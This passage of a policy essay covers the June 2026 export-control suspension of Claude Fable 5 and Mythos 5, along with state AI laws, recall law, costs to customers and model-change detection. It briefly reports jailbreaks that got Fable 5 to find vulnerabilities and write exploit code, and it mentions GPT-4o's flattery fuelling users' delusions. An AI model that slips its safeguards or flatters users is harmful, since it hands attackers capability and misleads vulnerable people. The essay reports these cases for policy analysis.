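### Export controls on a hosted model

American export law covers technology and software as well as physical goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence.

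This law is hard to apply to a hosted model, because the customer receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS had generally held that using software over the internet is not in itself an export of that software. The government's June 2026 directive instead required a licence for access to the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad.

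According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the directive rested on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows it to notify a company individually that certain exports need a licence. VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* cites BIS guidance that the bureau can send such a notice, known as an "is informed" letter, when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to specified end uses.

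These provisions let the government act quickly, since a letter takes effect without a public rule or a prior hearing. It is doubtful that they justify a ban on every foreign national. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence uses and users, mostly in a short list of countries, while such a ban also covers people with no connection to either, such as a Canadian nurse asking Fable 5 about a spreadsheet. The government's best argument is that it can't tell in advance which foreign customer will pass the model's help to a hostile intelligence service, but that argument would apply equally to any capable model that foreigners can use.

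An export control restricts access by nationality rather than ordering a recall, so the provider can still serve American citizens. But a provider that can't check its users' citizenship may have to suspend access for everyone to be sure of complying.

A company has few ways to contest an "is informed" letter. It can apply for a licence or appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the law that normally lets courts review federal agencies' actions. The company can still bring constitutional claims. A company in the EU that received an order under Article 93 would have more procedural protection than an American company that received such a letter.

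### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that relied on cooperation. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the agencies would also use these tests to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days to develop the tests, set the threshold and design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model.

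Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order's arrangement as a middle ground in which the government gets a formal way to review the most advanced systems and companies choose whether to take part. The order therefore doesn't let agencies demand a model for testing, delay its launch or take it out of service. An agency that found an alarming capability in a voluntary test would have to persuade the company to act or use another law.

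The executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). This relies on existing criminal law and targets people who misuse a model. The order also sets up a clearing house for AI cybersecurity, but neither measure gives anyone authority over a model already in service.

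### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

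California's definition of a critical safety incident covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. No injury is needed when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates safely would normally fall outside the definition, so California's law has the same gap as the EU's. The state must still give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so an outsider can go to the government without the company's help.

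New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. This limit is much shorter than California's usual one, but a company could delay its report by taking longer to make that determination. Both states can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for later ones.

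California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to say how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses incident reports and audits.

Neither the California nor the New York law gives an official the power to order a model offline. A state attorney general might ask a judge for an injunction under older consumer protection law, for instance if a company had lied about its safeguards. This would be slow, and the attorney general would have to prove that the company deceived people rather than that the model is dangerous. The state laws may also not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

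### What ordinary recall law can offer

Recall law for household goods has dealt with many of these problems for decades. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) administers the Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers products such as toys, heaters and furniture.

| Question | Consumer goods under the American Act | How it fits a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Well: cloud resellers and downstream developers may notice a fault before the provider does |
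| What must they report? | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt | Well, if the law defines a serious jailbreak precisely |
| How soon? | Within 24 hours of having enough information, usually after no more than 10 working days of investigation | Reasonably well, though the provider may need to start a repair sooner |
| Who proves the danger? | The CPSC's staff, at a hearing, if the company refuses to act | Poorly, because the provider holds most of the evidence |
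| What does the buyer get? | Repair, replacement or a refund | Repair fits very well, the others less so |

The most useful difference is that a company must tell the CPSC when it learns that its heater could catch fire, without waiting for a fire. An equivalent rule for language models would require a provider to report a confirmed jailbreak with a large capability gain, even if a search of its logs found no misuse. The severity scales that providers are already developing could supply the threshold, as long as the provider isn't the only one scoring the jailbreak.

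Repair is also much easier for a hosted model, because it doesn't depend on owners seeing a notice and returning the product. Tesla did something similar in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autopilot system and updated the software in most of them over the internet. This counted as a recall under American law even though the cars stayed with their owners, whereas the same kind of fix to a language model would be called a safeguard update.

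A fallback model is roughly equivalent to a replacement, and a credit for unused service is roughly equivalent to a refund. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation generally gives consumers a choice between at least two of the three remedies. That rule would be hard to apply to a subscriber who wants the recalled model back and considers the fallback inferior.

Other parts of recall law don't carry over to language models. American law defines a consumer product as an "article", and a model that stays on somebody else's server looks more like a service. What counts as a defect is also less clear. A heater that catches fire in normal use is defective, but a jailbroken model gives harmful help because somebody worked hard to make it do so. The person who gains most from a jailbreak also wants it to keep working, unlike the owner of a dangerous heater, so a provider can't describe the fault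 in as much detail as a heater's safety notice would.

The burden of proof needs the most adjustment. It makes sense to require the CPSC to prove that a heater is dangerous, because its staff can buy one and test it. A regulator of language models can examine the logs, or test a model with its safeguards removed, only if the provider cooperates or the law compels it to. The EU's powers to demand information and full access address this problem. Without similar powers, an American agency would have to rely on the provider's cooperation.

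### Should governments have a power of recall?

The main argument for a statutory power to order recalls is that commercial pressure discourages providers from withdrawing popular models. If two companies' models had the same fault, a regulator could order both to act, so that the more cautious company would not lose customers to the other.

The suspension of Fable 5 provides another argument, because it shows that a government without a recall power may simply use a different one. Export controls required the authorities to decide who was foreign, which had little to do with the reported fault. A recall statute could ask more relevant questions:

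- Does the fault give attackers a serious capability gain over every other tool they can readily obtain?
- Would a safeguard update or an access restriction contain it soon enough?
- Would taking the model away do less harm than leaving it in service, including to hospitals and others that depend on it?

The statute could require the agency to publish its reasons, with the technical details removed, and could give the provider a quick appeal to an independent court. Providers would then know what evidence to prepare, and customers would have some idea of how long an interruption might last.

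Critics can fairly object that this would be too slow. A jailbreak can spread in an afternoon and the provider can change a threshold in minutes, whereas the EU's full procedure could easily take months. An emergency order is faster only because it lets officials act on weaker evidence, which makes mistakes more likely. An appeal may not undo the harm, because if a court overturns a recall after three weeks, some customers will already have rebuilt their products on another model. A sensible compromise would let an emergency order expire after a few days unless the agency had shown a judge enough evidence to continue it. This would limit the damage from a mistaken order, although even a few days could harm customers with no backup.

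The objection about expertise is weaker than it was, because UK AISI's repeated success against OpenAI's safeguards shows that a government body can employ very capable testers. But besides finding jailbreaks, officials would have to compare the model with other tools. That comparison made Amazon's findings about Fable 5 look much less serious. Officials would also have to understand what customers use the model for, which the provider itself may not know. An agency could hire outside experts, as the EU plans to, though many of the best-qualified people have worked for the companies concerned.

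Political misuse is the hardest problem. A government could threaten a recall to punish a company for criticising it, to help a favoured competitor, or to make a model give more agreeable answers about the president. This is a reasonable objection to a recall power, but governments can already misuse export controls, where the courts have less say, so refusing to pass a recall law doesn't remove the danger. A badly written law could still make it worse. Even well-defended models have universal jailbreaks, so if the existence of one were enough for a recall, an official could justify action against almost any provider the government disliked. Requiring the agency to test rival models for the same fault, and to treat them the same way, would make such targeting much harder to hide.

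## Costs to customers and to the provider

Recalling a model can protect the public but also harm businesses that did nothing wrong. Downstream developers are usually affected first, because their products send requests to the model all day. Smaller changes, such as a new snapshot or a stricter classifier, can also break a product, and the developer may take longer to notice.

### What breaks when a model changes

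Developers write prompts to suit the way a particular model responds. Suppose an insurer's software asks a model for a claim number, a date and an amount in a fixed format, and a second program reads the result. If a new version of the model adds a polite sentence before the data, the second program may fail even though the data is correct. Longer responses can also raise the insurer's bill, because API customers commonly pay by the amount of text.

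The insurer also has to repeat its tests, which may need to be much larger than it expects. If the old version makes mistakes in 2% of cases and the new one in 3%, the insurer will have 50% more mistakes. Yet a test of 500 cases would show about 10 mistakes with the old version and 15 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insurer would need to test each version on about 3,800 cases with known correct answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

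Small changes matter even more for agents. If any error ruins a 50-step task, an agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish the task about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%. If an agent switches models partway through a task, the new model may also misread the plan and notes that the old one wrote.

In regulated industries, a developer may need permission to change its product. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve the device together with a plan for specified future changes. That plan is unlikely to cover a replacement model that a provider chooses at short notice. The maker might then have to switch off the AI feature while it gathers new evidence, even if the replacement is better.

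Removing a model causes a more obvious failure. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology blog, describes businesses whose calls to Fable 5 began returning errors on 12 June, before they had time to switch to an alternative. This is weak evidence of how many businesses had trouble, because the model had been on sale for only three days.

### Snapshots, second suppliers and fallbacks

A developer can protect itself against changes to a model's weights by pinning, or requesting a snapshot by name instead of using an alias. It can then test the next snapshot while customers continue to use the old one. However, pinning keeps only the weights constant, and it does not help if the provider withdraws the snapshot.

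A second supplier helps when a model is withdrawn only if it offers a different developer's model. A company that can reach Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon can switch if one platform has a technical fault, but not if Anthropic recalls the model everywhere. The second model also needs its own prompts and tests, which the company has to keep up to date even though it may hardly ever use the model.

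With automatic fallback, the developer's software sends a request elsewhere when the first model fails to answer. If two suppliers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year, compared with about 44 hours for either one alone. Failures are not always independent, because two suppliers may rent machines in the same data centre, or two models may share a weakness that leads both providers to restrict them in the same week.

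The software must also distinguish a breakdown from a refusal. If it sends every refused request to another company's model, a malicious user will sometimes get an answer that the first model's safeguards had blocked. A developer should generally switch to the second model when the first is unavailable, but stop when a safeguard refuses, and have a person review refusals that seem mistaken. The developer should also tell users which model is answering, since a weaker model may be adequate for summarising a meeting but not for checking a contract. Sending data to a second company may need its own privacy review, which the developer should complete before an emergency.

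### What providers promise in their contracts

Published API terms give customers much less protection than these precautions do. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and its policy on retiring models with the *Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service*. It uses the contract terms in force in 2025. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, and providers revise their published terms, so customers should check the version they accepted.

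| | Anthropic's own API | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned ending | At least 60 days for a publicly released model | At least 12 months for a service or an important function, unless Google replaces it with something materially similar |
| Availability | Service "as is", with no general guarantee of uptime | Uptime targets for the services that have a service-level agreement |
| Compensation | None for losses from a suspension of service | Credits against future bills when Google misses a target |
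| Emergency changes | Anthropic may suspend service because of a risk to it or a legal prohibition, and makes reasonable efforts to give notice | Google may suspend service over an urgent security problem, and may change it without the 12 months' notice to meet a legal duty or a material security risk |

Google's 12-month notice period is much longer than Anthropic's 60 days, but it covers a service, and a customer may need a particular model. Google could argue that a newer Gemini model is materially similar to an older one. A developer whose prompts work only with the older model might disagree, but its product would be failing while it argued the point. The retirement date that Google publishes for each model is therefore more useful for planning.

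OpenAI made a stronger commitment, 99.9% uptime, to customers who paid in advance for a fixed amount of capacity through its Scale Tier. Ordinary prepaid credits were non-refundable and expired after a year.

None of this would have helped much in June, because both Anthropic and Google reserve the right to act at once when the law requires it. Customers who pay by use also have little to reclaim, because they aren't charged for requests that the provider doesn't serve. Their real losses are their engineers' time and the refunds they owe to their own customers, which standard terms don't cover. A business that can't afford these losses should negotiate a specific remedy or buy insurance, and its contracts with its own customers should promise no more than its supplier does.

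### Detecting an unannounced change

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the results as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

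Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of ability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. They also tested composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was working out the answer. The programming result also reflected a change in behaviour. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these answers as failures even when the code inside was correct.

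The objection is right about the model's ability, but software that ran the model's code directly would still have broken. The study also compared two named snapshots, so it didn't show that OpenAI had secretly altered either of them. The developers at risk were those who used the alias instead of a named snapshot.

Later researchers built tests for a harder case, in which the name stays the same and the model behind it may not. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat the question as a comparison of two sets of samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and measures how similar the answers are:

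difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the test result should be close to zero. If it is larger than chance would explain, the models or their settings differ. With an average of only 10 answers per prompt, the best version of the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations it was tried on. When the test was applied to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Some may have compressed the model to save memory, and others may have had a software fault, so the result doesn't prove that 11 companies were cheating.

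Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but a customer can save answers on the day it approves the model and compare later answers with them. This reveals a change, but not whether it came from a new classifier, a new system prompt or new weights. False alarms are also common when many customers test. If 1,000 customers test an unchanged model every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 of them will get one each day.

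*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to detect changes to a model when the service reveals the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. The method requests a single token (a word or part of a word) and checks whether the average probabilities have changed. It detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many providers don't reveal these probabilities, partly because doing so helps competitors copy a model.

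A provider that wanted to hide a substitution could probably still do so. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on answers alone work poorly when a provider serves a slightly compressed model or substitutes another for only some requests. Customers therefore need providers to publish a dated record of changes, including changes to classifiers. The record needn't describe a jailbreak. An entry such as "Cyber classifier updated at 14:00" would be enough to save a developer several hours of looking for a fault in their own code.

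### When stability preserves a fault

Pinning a snapshot preserves its faults as well as the behaviour customers rely on. If a provider retrains a model to stop it giving dangerously wrong advice about medicines, customers who pinned the old snapshot will still receive that advice. Some won't know about the fix, and others will delay switching because they would have to repeat thousands of tests. The provider can reduce this problem by marking the old snapshot as faulty, telling customers what kind of error to expect and setting an early date for its withdrawal. If the fault is severe, the provider should withdraw the snapshot even though some products will break.

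Individual users can resist a change as strongly as businesses do. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without advance notice. Many users protested. Some had built their work routines around the old model, and others had grown attached to its warm manner and described its removal as the loss of a friend. OpenAI began restoring it for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

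On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users just 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The retirement did not affect the API, so developers could keep using the model for the time being.

The protest put OpenAI in an awkward position, because the warmth people missed was hard to separate from the model's tendency to flatter them. OpenAI had already rolled back one especially sycophantic update, and in November 2025 several families sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives' delusions or suicides. Removing a model hurts users who are attached to it, and they deserve a decent period of notice, but their attachment is poor evidence that the model is safe.

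### What a suspension costs the provider

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a public share sale, describes the provider's side in unusual detail. Financial Express reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, mostly from customers who paid by usage. That is about $90 million a day for the whole company.

Anthropic was growing too fast for a half-year average of $90 million a day to describe June. That is one reason why multiplying this average by the 18 days or so for which Fable 5 was unavailable, which gives $1.6 billion, would be the wrong way to calculate what the suspension cost. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives revenue for the second and third quarters, and subtraction gives the first.

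| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Average per day | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $53 million | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $127 million | 144% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $184 million | 47% |

Anthropic kept earning revenue because its other models stayed available and many customers could move their work to them. According to *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation* (2026), a forecast by the AI research company FutureSearch, the fast-growing Claude Code business ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not affect. FutureSearch left its median forecast for Anthropic's annual recurring revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion.

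A better estimate would take the revenue that the suspended models would have earned and subtract what customers spent on Anthropic's other models instead. At 20% of the second quarter's average daily revenue, the suspended models would have earned about $25 million a day. If 80% of this work moved to Opus, which then cost half as much per word of output, Anthropic would have recovered about $10 million a day and lost $15 million, or roughly $275 million over 18 days. The 20% and 80% are guesses, and the estimated loss changes in proportion to the first. Even this much lower estimate is more than a quarter of the $974 million in operating income that Anthropic reported for the quarter. The company could save little during the suspension because it pays for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it.

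Losing customers permanently could cost more. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They spent an average of about $6 million a day each, so if one left for good, Anthropic would lose $275 million in revenue in about six weeks. Many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Leaving is also easier for customers who buy through cloud marketplaces, because the same marketplaces sell rival models. Sales through these marketplaces made up 48% of revenue in the first half of the year.

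The slower growth in the third quarter doesn't show that this happened. Most of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The newsletter thezvi attributes the slowdown to disappointing Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and customers' objections to Anthropic's data retention rule, and mentions claims that usage also dips in the summer. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

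Anthropic has warned investors that government action like that behind the suspension could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Apart from government action, the company warns that it may find new abilities in a model only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. These warnings are weak evidence of how likely another recall is because they come from a prospectus. A prospectus lists almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

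### Reasons to delay and reasons to hurry

A provider that charges per request loses revenue as soon as it restricts a model. The restriction also disappoints customers who have seen no sign of danger and may never learn whether it prevented any harm. The newest model is the hardest to withdraw. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

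These losses are worse for a provider that acts alone. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention rule in June, it predicted that the rule would endanger its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports both this prediction and customers' complaints. During the dispute, Anthropic said the rule carried "real costs for us with customers" but helped it study and stop jailbreaks.

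OpenAI did not adopt the same data retention requirement. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August, and that Anthropic revealed its compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than a month later. Competition was evidently not the only cause, because Anthropic had worked on the design with its customers and three cloud companies. Still, a rule Anthropic had called necessary for safety lasted about three months before the company offered a temporary exemption. It is difficult for a company to maintain a safeguard that customers dislike when its rival doesn't require it.

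Other fears push a provider to act sooner. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports that Anthropic tells investors people could sue it over harm caused by its models. A company that knew about a dangerous fault and kept selling the model would be in a weak position in court. The threat of a forced shutdown may have a similar effect. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the cloud analyst David Linthicum says OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. He was criticising such orders, which he thought would discourage research, but hesitation would be welcome if it led a company to test its safeguards for longer.

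A company has more reason to fear government action when it is about to sell shares. Fortune (2026) suggested that open hostility with the Trump administration could have obstructed Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and said that the company relied heavily on federal contracts. But government contracts made up under 2% of revenue, according to the prospectus, so investors' opinion was probably the larger concern. FutureSearch's forecast supports this, though it is only one forecaster's judgement. After the suspension began, FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance of a share sale by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and its pessimistic estimate of the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. Its central estimates barely changed. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about a month before the forecast's central date.

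Fear of the government doesn't necessarily lead to good safety decisions. It encourages a provider to fix whatever officials have noticed, which may be a minor jailbreak, and to say less about faults officials haven't noticed. Fear of liability has the same weakness if the provider believes nobody will be able to trace the harm to its model.

One provider's conduct can also affect the others. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and new regulation that hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore bears the full cost of its own caution, while its competitors share the benefit.

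Anthropic's structure gives it some room to resist commercial pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission of responsible AI development and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't easily remove them for recalling a profitable model. But nothing in this structure requires a costly recall, and the founders have a great deal of their own money in the company.

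### Cutting off a customer for business reasons

A provider can use the same controls against a customer when nobody has found a fault. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a popular programming tool. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a direct competitor. OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement.

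Customers can lose access to a model with little notice. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the programming tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

Cursor was in a better position than many developers would be, because it already bought Claude on a large scale and could offer its users another model. A developer with only one supplier has reason to expect trouble if its ownership changes, especially if the buyer competes with that supplier.

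Providers have good reason to keep business decisions separate from safety decisions. If a provider cut off a competitor's access for business reasons and called it a safety measure, customers would be less likely to believe its next real warning. Outsiders can test such a claim by checking whether the provider imposed the same limit on other customers whose use carried the same risk.

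## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, step by step

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 tested most of this procedure within about three weeks. Outside researchers found a fault, the provider and the government disagreed about how serious it was, and the models went offline, then came back with a new safeguard. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from officials and company sources who spoke to reporters anonymously, so some important points are still disputed.

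| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | 3 before |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a jailbreak in Fable 5 | 1 before |
| 12 June | The export control directive arrives and Anthropic suspends both models | 0 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations | 14 after |
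| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 18 after |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 after |

Fable 5 was offline for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June, and for parts of 12 June and 1 July. Press reports differ on the length of time before the suspension. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) gives 72 hours, while Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) gives four days.

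### Before the report

Anthropic expected people to attack Fable 5's safeguards. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. At launch, the company warned that somebody would probably find one eventually.

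Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says that the company told the government about the launch several times in advance and that the government did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the launch. The difference matters because an administration official complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. If officials approved the launch after the same warning, they accepted that risk too.

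Officials were already unhappy about who could use Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Axios reports that the administration had threatened export controls over this dispute a couple of weeks before it imposed them. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Officials had therefore considered such controls before Amazon found anything.

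### Amazon's report

Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards were meant to block. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another subject. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the finding and that the officials urged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' frontier models.

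It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, but they name no source, and Anthropic does not say in either of its two public accounts when it first saw the report. Even if Amazon did, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the finding reached a member of the Cabinet.

It is also unclear why Amazon was testing the model. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, Amazon had good reason to answer them directly, but it should have sent Anthropic the details at the same time.

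The government may have had other evidence. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not say what they reported. UK AISI had also made progress against Fable 5's safeguards. According to an account quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), two further days of testing extended a jailbreak so that it sometimes allowed several steps of malicious tool use. This sounds more serious than Amazon's finding, because a model that carries out part of an attack saves the attacker more work than one that lists flaws. But it was not clear whether the British result influenced the directive, and most reporting suggests that Amazon's finding prompted it.

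### The demand to withdraw the models

Both sides agree that on Friday 12 June, before sending any written order, officials told Anthropic to take the models down. They disagree about how long the discussions lasted, what information officials gave, and whether Anthropic could have kept the models online by fixing the jailbreak.

Officials told Axios that they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the effort lasted nearly 24 hours. That is hard to reconcile with the other times, because the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. The effort would have had to start early on Thursday evening, but Axios says Amazon shared its report on Thursday night.

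A source at Anthropic described a much shorter warning, saying that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. Axios places this deadline before the written order, as do Herrera and Nolan. The Decoder places it after the order, which is probably a mistake, because the other two accounts disagree and Anthropic took more than four hours to shut the models down once the order arrived.

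The claim that officials gave Anthropic the option of fixing the jailbreak comes mainly from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is second-hand. In Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, the administration also demanded a fix or a withdrawal, but Anthropic's source mentioned only a takedown.

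Accounts of Anthropic's reply also conflict. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company at first refused to do anything because it didn't consider the problem real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Both could be partly right if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model but kept discussing the finding. Anthropic said publicly that evening that the jailbreaks it had seen were benign or minor, which makes a refusal to withdraw the model plausible.

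Ninety minutes was too short to retrain a classifier, but it may have been long enough to lower its threshold or to send all recognisable cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Neither side's account mentions anyone proposing either measure.

### Why everyone lost access

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to users abroad or to foreign nationals anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and the government had described the jailbreak only verbally.

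Anthropic was still allowed to serve American citizens, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Its other models stayed available.

The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios notes that many foreign-born staff needed the models for their work. The directive, which was prompted by a weakness in the safeguards, could therefore have stopped some of the people best able to fix that weakness from using the model.

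The earlier dispute over foreign access is a more plausible reason than the jailbreak for the government's decision to include Mythos 5. Mythos users were vetted organisations that already had access to its cyber abilities with fewer safeguards, so they didn't need a way around Fable 5's classifiers. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware says Semafor reported a suspicion that such a group had accessed Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

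The suspension alarmed other governments. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and French politicians argued that their country could not depend on technology that a foreign government could switch off. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days, but the same directive against an established model would have been much more dangerous.

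### How serious the finding was

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's jailbreak provided no real capability gain. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models and published the results when the controls ended.

| Task from Amazon's report | Models that Anthropic says could do it |
|---|---|
| Identify the vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
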